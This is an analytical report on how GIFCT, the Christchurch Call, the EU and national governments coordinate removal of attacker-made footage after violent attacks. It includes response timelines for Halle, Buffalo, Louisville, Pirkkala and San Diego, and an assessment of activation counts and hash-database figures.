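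Australia's protocol covers terrorist material and also "abhorrent violent conduct", a category defined in the country's Criminal Code and Online Safety Act. Australian officials can therefore act on a filmed killing without first establishing a terrorist motive.

More is public about New Zealand's process, which the Department of Internal Affairs leads. An online crisis, in the department's definition, involves significantly harmful content that spreads widely across countries or platforms and is likely to do significant harm to New Zealanders who see it. Officials rate two things, the consequences for New Zealanders and how viral the content is, and the combination leads to one of three levels. New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *How NZ responds to online crises* gives these examples:

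- **Business as usual:** The normal procedures apply, as they do for most harmful content.
- **Increased monitoring:** Staff follow normal procedures but keep watching the content. The example is the 2019 attack in Halle, Germany.
- **Crisis:** The department activates an online crisis response. The example is Christchurch.

The process also connects to the department's general Incident Management Plan, which a manager there released in response to a freedom of information request (Love, 2022). She withheld the details for joining the department's crisis meetings and calls, to protect staff from improper pressure. Such contact arrangements work only while outsiders cannot flood them, which is one good reason governments publish so little about them.

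The table compares the six protocols, with the GIFCT and EU rows updated. All are voluntary, so the last column lists what participants agree to do, not what the law requires.

| Protocol | Who activates it | Content covered | Bystander footage | What participants do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFCT's PCI (since September 2025) | Operating Board of member companies | Anything the attacker made that relates directly to the attack | Excluded | Members receive alerts, can share hashes and apply their own rules |
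| Christchurch Call's CRP | Participating governments; unclear who has to agree | Content that shows or calls for imminent serious harm to life, with a link to a suspected terrorist or violent extremist attack | Case by case | Governments and companies contact each other and share information |
| EU Online Crisis Response Framework (since March 2026) | Member states, with Europol; companies could also raise the alarm under the 2023 procedure | Illegal content after a terrorist attack, with alerts before a full crisis | Case by case in 2022; Commission guidance promised | Police and companies exchange alerts, referrals and information on removals |
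| United Kingdom | Not stated in the 2022 mapping | Extreme violent content that shows or calls for imminent serious harm to life | Covered above a threshold if it breaks the platform's terms | Government and companies step up communication |
| Australia | Not stated in the 2022 mapping | Terrorist material and abhorrent violent conduct | Case by case | Government and companies step up communication |
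| New Zealand | Department of Internal Affairs | Significantly harmful content that spreads widely and is likely to harm New Zealanders | Case by case | Agencies, companies and civil society share information and coordinate |

### How an alert passes from one protocol to another

New Zealand's foreign ministry describes the Call's, GIFCT's and the EU's protocols as "an interlinking communications network". They are linked mainly by people who warn each other. No published rule makes the activation of one protocol trigger another.

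Suppose an attacker outside the EU broadcasts a shooting on a large platform. If the platform belongs to GIFCT, its moderators tell GIFCT's staff and other members. Once the board activates a PCI, GIFCT alerts the affected government. That government can then use the CRP to reach officials elsewhere and companies that support the Call. If the video starts to spread in Europe, the platform or a member state can alert Europol, which warns other companies and can set up its own coordination team. A government can also raise the first alert, for instance when police learn of the footage before any moderator does.

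The owners made these handovers easier by developing their protocols with one another's in mind. Officials who use the CRP and the EU Crisis Protocol worked from the same risk matrix, so they could discuss an event in the same terms. The mapping describes GIFCT's Content Incident Protocol as built out of the CRP and "docked" into it. But GIFCT's protocol came out two months before the CRP, so the two must have been developed in parallel.

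Each protocol's owner still decides for itself whether to activate it, and two owners can judge the same attack very differently. GIFCT activated the Content Incident Protocol, then its only level of response, for the Halle attack, which New Zealand places at its middle level. They differ because GIFCT considered whether the video was spreading on its members' platforms, while New Zealand considers how much harm New Zealanders will suffer. A warning from abroad can still be useful to an owner that decides not to activate its own protocol.

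The differences in scope can cause problems, however. If the only footage of an attack comes from witnesses, the British government may be dealing with a crisis while GIFCT's members have no PCI under which to share hashes. A smaller problem is that officials who find a new version of an attacker's video cannot add its hash to GIFCT's database themselves. They have to send the video or its address to a company and wait for the company to add the hash.

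Companies risk getting several versions of the same warning. A large platform may belong to GIFCT, support the Christchurch Call and take part in the EU Internet Forum, so its staff could spend the first hour of a crisis answering three sets of questions about one video.

### What the joint exercises found

Governments and companies have rehearsed these handovers several times but have published little about what went wrong.

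The first exercise took place at Europol's headquarters in The Hague on 11 September 2019, before ministers had adopted the EU protocol. The Regional Cooperation Council's *Fighting Terrorism Online* gives the date and says the purpose was to put the protocol into operation, but it reports no findings.

In early December that year, Google and YouTube hosted a two-day workshop in Wellington to test the CRP alongside the other protocols. Participants worked through deliberately confronting fictional attacks, according to Scoop's *Shared Crisis Response Protocol* (2019). Young (2019), in *YouTube’s Ongoing Commitment to the Christchurch Call*, counted 120 experts from governments, companies and civil society. He wrote that the organisers gathered "critical feedback" for GIFCT's working group on crisis response, but did not say what it was. Young worked for Google, which paid for the event.

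Europol and the Commission ran a larger exercise online in November 2021. Police and content regulators from 29 EU members and partner countries or bodies took part, with 13 companies, GIFCT, the Call and the Aqaba Process, a counterterrorism initiative led by Jordan. The organisers wanted to test communication in real time and see what happens when participants start more than one protocol for the same event. This was the most direct test of how the protocols connect, but Europol gave the conclusions and recommendations only to participants.

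Some results of the Europol exercise became public through the 2022 mapping, which cites the exercise when it calls for progress on two questions. One is when a company should volunteer information to police because someone's life is in danger. The other is how companies should preserve data that investigators at home or abroad may need, since removing content quickly can also destroy evidence.

GIFCT's working group held its own series of online exercises in 2022, focused mainly on human rights and communication. The April session showed how hard it is to sort footage by who filmed it and why someone shared it. The officials asked for an expert discussion, but in 2026 the Commission was still promising guidance on bystander footage.

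Most of the gaps that have become public therefore concern judgement and law. That may reflect what the participants were willing to publish as much as what they found. None of the accounts includes a simple measurement, such as the number of minutes between a government's first message and the last company's reply. The exercises brought together the people on the contact lists, which matters a lot because the system depends on them. But outsiders cannot tell whether responses got faster between 2019 and 2022.

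### The Call since 2024

New Zealand and France ran the Call themselves for its first five years. In November 2023 its leaders agreed to make the secretariat more stable, and in May 2024 Macron and Christopher Luxon, New Zealand's prime minister, announced an independent body, the Christchurch Call Foundation. Their announcement, which Scoop published as *Joint Statement Of Christopher Luxon And Emmanuel Macron*, reported that 56 governments and 19 online service providers supported the Call. It had 48 countries in September 2019, so most of the governments joined in the first few months.

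New Zealand's funding ended on 30 June 2024, and the Christchurch Call Foundation has since relied at least partly on philanthropy. The Carnegie Corporation's *The Christchurch Call Foundation* lists two grants from Carnegie, an American foundation, without giving the amounts. The first, in December 2024, was for 12 months to support the launch. The second, in March 2026, was for 24 months and includes better crisis response among its aims. GiveRadar's *The Christchurch Call Foundation*, a charity-comparison profile that draws on official filings, puts revenue at NZ$3.7 million for the 2025 financial year. It is not known how much of this goes to the CRP. The protocol should be cheap to run, but somebody has to keep the contacts current as officials and moderators change jobs.

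Paul Ash, who headed New Zealand's cyber policy office in 2019, is now the foundation's chief executive. In October 2026 he wrote in *Why Multistakeholder Action Matters More than Ever for Trust & Safety* (Ash, 2026) that many online safety forums were increasingly strained, that some were struggling to keep their participants, and that attention and resources had moved towards AI. He has an interest in saying so, because his foundation competes for both. Still, a network of this kind can decay without anybody noticing until the next attack, when someone tries to call a contact who has left.

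InternetNZ's *Realising the potential of the Christchurch Call* reports that civil society groups at one of the Call's summits asked governments and companies to involve them more in crisis response, because people from the affected community can help identify an appropriate response. The mapping had made a similar recommendation, and suggested that outside researchers could also help companies find copies of a video.

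There appears to be no public record of a government activating the CRP. GIFCT publishes the place and date of each of its activations, but the Call seems to publish nothing comparable. Governments may never have formally activated the CRP, or they may have done so without announcing it. Officials may also use the protocol regularly by phoning the people on the list, without ever activating it. The New Zealand officials wrote in 2022 that the protocols in general had led to few coordinated removals but had strengthened relationships and improved communication. Those officials helped to run the system, and outsiders have no list of the Call's activations against which to check their assessment.

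## How did the response go at Halle, Buffalo and later attacks?

GIFCT's public notices rarely include the time of the attack or of the first removal by a platform, but police statements and news reports fill some of the gaps. For five attacks, there is enough information to work out how long GIFCT took to raise the alarm.

### The delay from attack to alert

All times in the table are local.

| Attack | Attack began | First removal by a platform | GIFCT activated | Delay from attack | Activation lasted |
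|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halle, Germany, 9 October 2019 | About noon | About an hour after the stream began | 7.09 pm | About 7 h 10 min | 22 h 8 min |
| Buffalo, US, 14 May 2022 | About 2.30 pm | Within 2 minutes of the first shots | 4.52 pm | About 2 h 20 min | 25 h 39 min |
| Louisville, US, 10 April 2023 | About 8.30 am | Time not public | 12.02 pm | About 3 h 30 min | 15 h 58 min |
| Pirkkala, Finland, 20 May 2025 | About 10.42 am | Time not public | 5.13 pm | About 6 h 30 min | 26 h 26 min |
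| San Diego, US, 18 May 2026 | About 11.42 am | No platform is known to have stopped the stream | 8.18 am the next day | About 20 h 35 min | 45 h 39 min |

The starting time for Halle comes from a news report carried by Citi Newsroom. The times for the three American attacks are roughly when police received the first calls: 2.31 pm in Buffalo, about 8.30 am in Louisville according to The Independent's *Louisville attack shows challenge of curbing violent videos*, and about 11.42 am in San Diego according to the San Diego Police Department's *Islamic Center Shooting Information*. The time for Pirkkala is less certain because it comes from *Finland Alert* (2025), a bulletin by the private security firm MAX Security.

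GIFCT's own times also need care. Its staff often write "EST", the abbreviation for winter time on the US east coast, in months when clocks there are an hour ahead. GIFCT's list of Content Incident Protocol (CIP) activations puts Halle at 1.09 pm "EST", but the timeline it published at the time gives 10.09 am Pacific time, and the two match only if both mean summer time. For Pirkkala, the list uses "EST" where the original notice correctly uses "EDT". The San Diego notice also uses "EST", in May, and almost certainly means summer time. If "EST" were correct, the delay would be an hour longer. The list has a larger error for a 2020 shooting in Glendale, Arizona, which it puts at noon Eastern time. GIFCT's *Update on Glendale, AZ Shooting* (2020) gives 9 pm Pacific time, which is midnight in the east.

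The delays have not steadily shortened. The shortest was in 2022 and the longest was in the most recent of the five cases. They depend on more than how fast GIFCT's board decides, because GIFCT can't activate until somebody finds footage made by the attacker and sees that it is spreading. GIFCT has published the steps in between only for Halle.

### Halle, October 2019

The Halle gunman attacked a synagogue and a kebab shop and streamed the attack for 35 minutes on Twitch, Amazon's livestreaming service. About five people watched live, according to Twitch figures reported by Fortune (2019). Twitch then automatically saved a recording, which more than 2,000 people watched in the half hour before the company removed it. Twitch said that it had not recommended the video to anyone and that people seemed to be coordinating through other messaging services to share it.

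GIFCT (2019) published a timeline of its response to the Halle attack, converted here to German time. The founding companies first contacted each other at about 2 pm, two hours after the attack. Witnesses had reported that the gunman wore a camera, so the companies knew there might be a video. GIFCT learned of one at about 6.15 pm, when copies were already circulating on services outside the forum. The board activated the CIP 54 minutes later.

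So about six of the seven hours passed before GIFCT knew about the video. Twitch, which belonged to GIFCT through Amazon, had probably removed the recording soon after 1 pm, if the stream began around the time of the attack. That would be about five hours before GIFCT says it became aware of the video. GIFCT's timeline does not explain the gap. Either Twitch did not tell the other companies promptly, or the news did not reach the people who ran the protocol.

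Once the CIP was active, members shared hashes of 36 visually distinct videos, far fewer than the roughly 800 that Facebook shared after Christchurch. GIFCT also alerted the German government and Europol. It ended the activation at 5.17 pm the next day, after attempts to upload the video had fallen significantly.

Copies of the Halle attack video survived mainly on a few fringe services with little or no moderation, according to Tech Against Terrorism, a United Nations-backed organisation that helps smaller platforms. Its analysis, republished by VOX-Pol as *What can we learn from the online response to the Halle terrorist attack?*, found that most small platforms acted promptly, and that larger companies helped some of them find the video. But a researcher counted about 15,600 accounts that had viewed it on a single messaging service, not including private channels.

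Adam Hadley, Tech Against Terrorism's director, said that sharing the hash "seems to have prevented the virality of the video". His organisation works with GIFCT, and outsiders had little to check his judgement against because GIFCT and the companies declined to release figures for views or automatic removals, according to *Germany shooting*, an article archived by News Sniffer. Hadley complained that British news outlets had published security-camera footage of the attack, which the CIP did not cover.

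GIFCT called its first activation "productive" but promised to streamline its decisions, communicate more with outsiders and include future activations in its annual transparency report. It had also set a fixed point during activations for sharing some details with affected governments.

### Buffalo, May 2022

At Buffalo, Twitch reacted much faster, but far more people saw the footage. A white supremacist killed ten people at a supermarket in a mainly Black neighbourhood. He had copied large parts of his manifesto from the Christchurch attacker's and, like him, wore a helmet camera.

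Ofcom's *The Buffalo Attack* (2022) is one of the fullest outside accounts of the online response. The regulator held more than 20 meetings with companies, governments and researchers, though it made no formal findings of fact. About half an hour before the shooting, the gunman invited people to a private server on Discord, a chat service, where he kept a diary. Fifteen of them clicked on the invitation. Discord told Ofcom that nobody had reported him or the server before the attack.

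His stream on Twitch lasted just under 25 minutes, with the violence only at the end. Twitch cut it off at about 2.32 pm, within two minutes of the first shots. No more than 28 people had watched any part of it. Twitch attributes its speed to automatic detection, round-the-clock reviewers and an urgent channel for user reports. According to Stars and Stripes' *Only 22 saw the Buffalo shooting live. Millions have seen it since* (2022), the company would not explain exactly how it had reacted so quickly, in case others exploited the information.

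Twitch did this on its own, more than two hours before GIFCT's alert, but too late to stop a copy from leaving the service. Ofcom considered it likely, though unproven, that a viewer had recorded the stream and passed it on. Twitch said nobody had made the copy with its own tools.

#### What the activation added

GIFCT activated the CIP at 4.52 pm. Members were already exchanging information by then (GIFCT, 2022), so some companies may have started looking for copies before the formal alert. Four days earlier, GIFCT had practised using the CIP with members and outside experts in an exercise based on a fictional attack.

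By the time GIFCT ended the activation, at 6.31 pm on 15 May, members had added about 870 visually distinct items to the shared database, roughly 740 images and 130 videos. This gave each company far more versions to check against than its own moderators would have found. Most were still images, so people were doing more than re-uploading the whole video.

GIFCT's debrief, *Incident Response* (2022), described the total as a sign of "significant adversarial attempts to produce many variants". The 130 videos were more than three times the number at Halle but far below the 800 after Christchurch. The drop since Christchurch might mean that fewer people tried to evade detection, or that companies' matching had improved and they needed fewer new hashes.

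#### The copy that the hashes could not reach

The most widely viewed copy was on a small video host that did not belong to GIFCT. People viewed it more than 3 million times before the host removed it, according to a Washington Post investigation carried by Stars and Stripes. The Post had emailed the company early on Sunday, the day after the attack, and received an automatic reply saying that its staff worked Monday to Friday. The host removed the video that afternoon.

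Much of the copy's audience came from larger platforms. A single Facebook post linking to it drew more than 500 comments and 46,000 shares, and Facebook left the post up for more than ten hours. Facebook told some users who reported the link that it did not break the rules. Meta, Facebook's parent company, later said that the link did break the rules, and blocked people from posting links to the video. Meta told Ofcom that mainly links to copies elsewhere, rather than the footage itself, had spread on Facebook and Instagram.

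Hash matching could not catch those posts because a link contains no video to compare. Facebook would probably have blocked the footage automatically if a user had uploaded it directly.

A company can block the address instead, as Meta eventually did, and sharing it would let other companies do the same. GIFCT had announced the year before that it would add such addresses, identified by Tech Against Terrorism, to the database. The system was not ready when the attack happened, even though a link had already helped the Christchurch video to spread. Three years later, the database still had no category for web addresses.

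GIFCT had the same problem with the manifesto. Its first notice said that the document qualified for the database, but members could not yet add hashes of PDF files. They could presumably share hashes of pages saved as images, but those would not match the PDF itself.

#### Platforms outside the alert

Companies outside GIFCT had to rely on their own staff or other sources of help. TikTok, which joined only in 2025, started an internal crisis procedure and assigned more people to search for the material. Tech Against Terrorism can warn any platform about terrorist material, regardless of membership. By 19 May it had found 105 unique copies of the video and manifesto on 26 platforms. This work reached services that GIFCT's alert did not, though a warning is of limited use to a company with no staff on duty to read it.

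Private messages were even harder to deal with. Several people told Ofcom that the material had probably spread through closed groups, where platforms often do not use automatic detection, but that this would be difficult to prove. New Zealand officials had direct evidence that people had sent videos of both the Buffalo and Christchurch attacks to victims of the Christchurch shootings, with hateful messages. The New Zealand government contacted affected communities to warn them about the news coverage and offer support.

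#### What the debrief changed

GIFCT used its debrief to explain why the planned additions to the database mattered. It said it aimed to handle manifestos, terrorist groups' branded publications and web addresses later that summer. By the following April, members could share hashes of PDF files. The debrief made the existing plan more urgent, but the delay in carrying it out had already hampered the response.

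GIFCT also changed how it learns that an attack is under way. It described itself as a small organisation with limited capacity and said it had been trying out commercial services that detect reports of violence. Faster warnings would have helped at Halle, where GIFCT took hours to learn of the video. They would have made less difference at Buffalo, where Twitch, a GIFCT member, found and stopped the stream almost at once. The avoidable delay there was the two hours and 20 minutes between Twitch's discovery and the alert to everyone else. GIFCT has not published what happened in that time.

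New Zealand's Christchurch Call officials held their own debrief with governments, companies and civil society groups. The British Home Office also took part in international debriefs. Ofcom, which regulated Twitch and TikTok at the time, decided not to open formal investigations into the platforms it had assessed.

### Memphis and Louisville, 2022 and 2023

Four months after Buffalo, a gunman in Memphis, Tennessee, broadcast part of a series of shootings on Facebook. GIFCT activated the CIP at 8.06 pm local time on 7 September, while he was still at large. The shootings had begun before 1 am and went on until about 9 pm, so the delay from the first shot would be a poor measure of how quickly GIFCT responded. Members added about 50 distinct items in 18 hours, nearly all of them videos, according to GIFCT (2022).

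Ofcom compared the Buffalo and Memphis attacks and concluded that industry responses "appear to have played very little role in determining spread". GIFCT had activated the same protocol both times, but the Buffalo footage spread much more widely. A plausible explanation is that the Buffalo attacker had an existing audience of extremists who wanted to promote him, while the Memphis gunman had no known ideology. But Ofcom's conclusion about the industry goes further than two cases can support, because nobody knows how far the Buffalo video would have spread if GIFCT members had shared no hashes. The same report credits GIFCT and similar initiatives with a "notable impact" since Christchurch.

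The debrief on Memphis raised the question of whether members should hash an attacker's video when nobody has identified an extremist ideology behind the attack. The CIP's criteria had seemed to settle this. GIFCT said only that it was considering the matter. It published its summary three months late and promised to be quicker in future.

In April 2023, a bank employee in Louisville, Kentucky, killed five people at the bank and streamed the shooting on Instagram. Meta, which owns Instagram, said it removed the stream quickly. The Independent and other outlets, which carried an Associated Press report, asked how quickly and how many people had been watching, but Meta did not immediately answer.

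GIFCT activated the CIP at 12.02 pm and ended it at 4 am the next day. In that time, members added about three hashes, all of one video (GIFCT, 2023). A day after the shooting, clips were hard to find on the main social media platforms. Meta's own removal may be the main reason, since members added so few hashes during the alert. The alert could still have helped other companies catch that one video, but GIFCT has published no count of matches to show whether it did.

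After an attack in Perry, Iowa, GIFCT members added about seven hashes, according to GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2024). GIFCT said that a low number of hashes usually means few people have altered the footage to avoid detection, and that copies had not circulated widely on its members' platforms.

According to its Louisville notice, GIFCT alerted the US government and representatives of the EU's and the Christchurch Call's protocols. The Buffalo notice mentions neither protocol. GIFCT promised a debrief after Louisville but does not appear to have published what it found.

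### Pirkkala, May 2025

The last activation of the CIP followed a stabbing at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, where a 16-year-old wounded three other pupils, none fatally. Because the CIP covered video of attempted murder, the stabbing qualified for the same level of alert as Buffalo.

This time GIFCT's staff acted before the formal decision. GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2025) says they identified early reports of the violence, found the attacker's content on members' platforms and contacted those companies. The companies could then have removed the video straight away under their own rules. GIFCT did not publish when it sent these messages or when the video was first removed, so it is impossible to tell how much of the six and a half hours before activation was spent finding the video and how much was spent deciding what to do.

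GIFCT activated the CIP at 5.13 pm Finnish time and alerted the Finnish government, the EU Internet Forum and Europol. European officials could then decide whether to use their own protocol. They seem to have used it rarely. By October 2022, Ofcom knew of only one activation, after the murder of the French teacher Samuel Paty.

Members added 53 hashes, all of video, before GIFCT ended the activation at 7.39 pm the next day. This figure counts individual hashes, not distinct items, so it is not comparable with the 870 at Buffalo. The attacker had also published a manifesto. Members could now add hashes of such documents, and the lack of this tool had caused trouble at Buffalo, but none used it during the activation. Perhaps the manifesto was not spreading on their services.

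GIFCT said it might seek to reactivate the CIP if members reported a substantial rise in copies, acknowledging that footage can resurface after an alert ends. It also promised a debrief. Four months later it retired the CIP, but the review that led to this had begun in 2024, so Pirkkala was not the cause.

### San Diego, May 2026

Two teenagers killed three people at the Islamic Center of San Diego on 18 May 2026 and then died of gunshot wounds in their car. They left writings that cited the Christchurch attacker as a model. They also streamed the attack but, unlike the earlier attackers, did not use a public service.

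At least three people saw the San Diego attack live, according to CBS News' *Several people watched San Diego attack live on video calls, recordings show*, which analysed recordings from viewers. One had been on a private video call on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, for about 20 minutes before the shooting and appears to have shown the call to another person over a Discord video call. The second viewer recorded it. One viewer urged another to have someone call the police, but it isn't clear whether anyone did.

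The automatic detection and user reports that helped Twitch stop the Buffalo stream offer little protection on a private call. Signal can't see the content of encrypted calls, so only the viewers could have raised an alarm. Signal declined to comment to CBS News. Discord said it found no evidence that the stream originated on its service, which is consistent with CBS's account that someone relayed it there from Signal. Discord also preserved information about the attack and passed it to police.

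GIFCT activated a Perpetrator Content Incident (PCI) at 8.18 am local time on 19 May, more than 20 hours after the first emergency call. The public record does not show when the recording began to circulate openly. GIFCT may have acted within minutes if the recording surfaced only that morning, but the alert was very late if it was already spreading on the evening of the attack. GIFCT's staff and members were exchanging information before the activation, but GIFCT (2026) does not specify when they started or when they first found the recording.

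The new framework should have made an earlier warning easier, because GIFCT could have started with an Incident Advisory. But GIFCT's list of activations shows no advisory before the PCI for San Diego. Informal messages may have given that warning instead, at least to members whose staff were following them.

Members added about 110 distinct items over nearly 46 hours, compared with 826 in 31 hours at Kuching five months later. GIFCT announced the activation publicly after 33 minutes, less than half the time it took at Buffalo. Copies still reached websites that collect such material and whose operators have no interest in removing it.

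The attackers had relied on other people to turn a private call into a public video. In August, prosecutors in North Carolina charged a 17-year-old girl with murder by aiding and abetting, and with conspiracy. The district attorney said she had recorded the stream and published the attackers' manifesto (Johnson, 2026, *Teen who recorded San Diego mosque shooting livestream has been charged*). The case may reveal more about how the recording spread than GIFCT has released. GIFCT promised a debrief on San Diego, but does not appear to have published any findings about the 20 hours before its alert.

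## How often is the protocol activated, and is there evidence that it works?

San Diego and Kuching were two of the ten Perpetrator Content Incidents (PCIs) that GIFCT activated between late March and late October 2026. It had activated the old Content Incident Protocol (CIP) only nine times in the five and a half years from Halle to Pirkkala. GIFCT's public list of activations of every type had 63 entries by 10 November 2026:

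| Year | Types that let members share hashes of the attacker's content (CIP, CI, PCI) | Other types | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2020 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2021 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2022 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 2023 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2024 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2025 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 2026, to 10 November | 10 | 18 | 28 |

The 2019 figure includes the response to Christchurch, which GIFCT lists as a "prototype" because the protocol did not exist yet. The 18 other activations in 2026 were 11 Incident Advisories and seven Digital Footprint Incidents.

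The PCI replaced both the CIP and the middle-ranking Content Incident (CI), so the fairest comparison is with the two combined. GIFCT activated a CI or CIP 11 times between October 2019 and their retirement in September 2025, about once every six months. In 2026 it activated a PCI about once a month. At its annual members' meeting in November, GIFCT (2026) reported a record number of activations but did not explain the increase.

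### Why the numbers rose

Activations rose from 14 in 2025 to 28 in 2026, and the locations of the attacks are the best clue that this was not simply because GIFCT became readier to activate. If that were the reason, activations for attacks in the United States should have risen too, but they fell from eight to two. The other 26 activations in 2026 were spread over 17 countries, and activations for attacks in the European Union rose from one to ten.

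Research on school attacks fits this pattern. *How the true crime community is fueling a global school violence crisis*, published in December 2026 by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, examines attacks linked to an online subculture in which some young people imitate earlier killers. ISD counted at least 22 such attacks in 15 countries outside the United States from August to October 2026, compared with three in the same months of 2025. It found no apparent increase in the United States. GIFCT's activations outside the United States rose from one to 13 between the same two periods. The two counts may cover different attacks, and ISD counted attacks whether or not there was footage, but the resemblance is hard to dismiss as a coincidence.

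European security services give a less alarming account. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and found that national threat assessments were broadly stable. But most of those reports came out in 2025, before the increase. They also deal with terrorism and extremism, so they may not include a school attack by a teenager with no clear cause.

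GIFCT's wider criteria probably account for some of the rise. A PCI can cover a photograph or a written statement, while the CIP required video of killing or attempted killing. San Diego would have qualified as a CIP, and so would the first PCI, in December 2025, when an attacker livestreamed a stabbing near Moscow. The three PCIs of October 2026 are harder to judge. The notices for Umhlali, Bistrița and Kuching all use the same sentence about content "in video and image form", without specifying whether any of it showed a killing. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many PCIs would have met the old criteria.

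But the new criteria can't explain the timing. They haven't changed since September 2025, yet GIFCT activated only two PCIs between then and May 2026, and then nine by late October. Activations had also started to rise before the redesign, with six from January to August 2025, one more than in all of 2024.

Membership also grew, from 39 companies at the end of 2025 to 44 in November 2026. More members means more moderators who might notice footage, and more services on which its spread would matter to GIFCT. Which companies joined may matter more than how many, since TikTok, Snap and Roblox, which joined in 2025, have many teenage users. But X, formerly Twitter, left that year. Outsiders can't test this explanation because GIFCT's notices don't name the services on which members found the footage.

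GIFCT may also have lowered its threshold in practice. Members added about four visually distinct items after the attack in Umhlali, South Africa, and three after the one in Bistrița, Romania, which suggests that the footage barely spread. But there were similar cases under the old protocol, such as Louisville and Perry.

GIFCT and its members exchanged information about 113 violent incidents in 2025. GIFCT has not yet published the equivalent figure for 2026, which would help explain why activations doubled. If the number of incidents has also doubled, the likely cause is more violence, or at least more violence that GIFCT hears about. If it is still near 113, GIFCT is activating the protocol for a larger share of the incidents it learns about. For now, the best-supported explanation is an increase in attacks outside the United States, and the redesign probably added to the number of activations.

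### What the rules leave out

In 2025, 99 of the 113 incidents led to no activation. That was probably right for most of them, because many violent attacks leave nothing online for companies to look for. But the rules also limit what companies can share after some attacks that reach enormous audiences.

GIFCT treated the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 as only an Incident, although Hamas gunmen filmed killings and the attack seems to have met the criteria for a CIP. GIFCT's list gives no reasons for any classification. Because the attack was classed as an Incident, it has no label of its own in GIFCT's report for 2025, which breaks down the hashes in its database by attack. Members may have added some of the footage under general labels, such as the one for graphic violence, but nobody can tell how much.

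The shooting of Charlie Kirk in Orem, Utah, in September 2025 shows the effect of excluding bystander footage. Audience members filmed it, and their videos spread at once. Poynter's *The haunting reach of political violence online* cites reporting that the footage had more than 11 million views, with millions more on Instagram, Threads, YouTube and Telegram. By comparison, the most viewed copy of the Buffalo video had about 3 million views. Many people came across the Kirk footage by accident, almost always on social media, because most news organisations stopped their clips before the shot.

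GIFCT classified Orem as an Incident Advisory, so members received updates but could not pool hashes. Each company had to decide for itself what to do about the videos. YouTube said it was removing "some graphic content", according to Fortune (2025). GIFCT has not explained the classification, but under its definitions the incident could not be a PCI unless the gunman had produced material himself. An advisory also suited the situation, because the gunman was still at large and the facts were unclear.

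GIFCT also classed the mass shooting at a Hanukkah gathering at Bondi Beach in Sydney, on 14 December 2025, as an Incident Advisory, again without giving a reason. The most likely reason is that the footage in circulation came from witnesses, as in Orem. Two days later GIFCT activated its first PCI, for the stabbing near Moscow, where the attacker stabbed one person and broadcast it. The incident types aren't meant to rank attacks by seriousness, but members could share hashes after the stabbing and not after the mass shooting.

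Well before Orem, some governments had recommended letting bystander footage trigger an activation in exceptional cases, according to GIFCT's *Handbook on Measuring and Evaluating Incident Response Online*, which a working group of officials, companies and outside experts wrote in 2023. Civil society groups wanted an assessment of the effects on human rights first. The 2025 redesign kept the rule excluding bystander footage.

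### What the hash counts measure

GIFCT's most detailed figures on individual attacks are its counts of hashes. At the end of 2025 the database held these totals for the 13 attacks with a label of their own:

| Attack | Year | Hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Udaipur, India | 2022 | 119,764 |
| Christchurch, New Zealand | 2019 | 90,772 |
| Buffalo, US | 2022 | 46,280 |
| Halle, Germany | 2019 | 32,258 |
| Odintsovo, near Moscow, Russia | 2025 | 6,652 |
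| Memphis, US | 2022 | 3,703 |
| Eskişehir, Türkiye | 2024 | 1,378 |
| Volgograd, Russia | 2024 | 840 |
| Levittown, US | 2024 | 757 |
| Glendale, US | 2020 | 572 |
| Pirkkala, Finland | 2025 | 99 |
| Perry, US | 2024 | 41 |
| Louisville, US | 2023 | 3 |

Four attacks account for 95% of these hashes. Udaipur has the most. The attackers there released a video of themselves killing one man, and GIFCT ranked the attack below Buffalo and Louisville at the time. GIFCT doesn't explain why Udaipur has more hashes than Christchurch. The video might have had a large audience, or one company might have hashed its copies more thoroughly than others do.

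Like the total for Kuching, the figures in the table count versions of the footage, not copies, so a total of 119,764 in one case and three in another does not show that the first response was more successful. If 10,000 people upload exactly the same file, one hash is enough to catch every copy. But if a single user makes 500 edits that each defeat the matching software, the companies need 500 hashes, even if almost nobody watches the results. The total therefore depends on how much people altered the footage and how hard companies looked for the altered versions.

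A high count can be good or bad news. It may mean that members searched well, or that the video got away from them.

The counts also keep growing after an activation ends. Members added about seven hashes during the Perry activation, and the total had reached 41 by the end of 2025. The Pirkkala count rose from 53 to 99 in about seven months. For the Halle attack, members hashed 36 distinct videos during the activation, and the label now has more than 32,000 hashes, partly because one video can have many hashes and partly because people were still uploading new versions years later. The counts for a 2019 attack and a 2025 attack therefore can't be compared fairly.

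The length of an activation is an uncertain guide to how long footage kept spreading, because it seems to depend partly on office hours. GIFCT says it considers upload attempts when it decides to end an activation, and the PCIs have lasted from about 23 hours for Schongau, in Germany, to about three days for Banga, in the Philippines. But at least nine of the 11 PCIs so far ended on a weekday between about 9 am and 5 pm, US Eastern time. The Banga activation began on a Friday and ended on the Monday, while the Rome activation began that same Monday and ended on Tuesday afternoon. The Banga footage may have spread for longer, but the weekend could also explain the difference.

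### What would count as evidence

GIFCT's framework has three aims: platforms should learn of terrorist content and respond to it faster, less of it should circulate, and companies, governments and civil society should communicate better. The first two can be measured, at least in principle, and the 2023 handbook lists many ways to measure them. Emil Gîrdan of the Romanian interior ministry, who wrote the chapter on metrics, divides these into measures for before, during and after an incident.

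The table sets some of the most useful measures against what outsiders can find out.

| Measure in the handbook | What is public |
|---|---|
| Time to activation | The time of activation, but usually not the time of the attack or the first upload |
| Time platforms take to remove flagged content | Occasional statements by one company, such as Twitch's after Buffalo |
| Number of users who saw the content before removal | Occasional statements by one company, such as Facebook's after Christchurch |
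| How many times each user was exposed to it | Not in GIFCT's notices |
| Removals that resulted from shared hashes, as opposed to a company's own tools | Not in GIFCT's notices |
| Altered copies that hashes of the original missed | Not in GIFCT's notices |
| Legitimate posts removed by mistake | Not in GIFCT's notices |

The other October notices give the same few figures as GIFCT's notice for Kuching.

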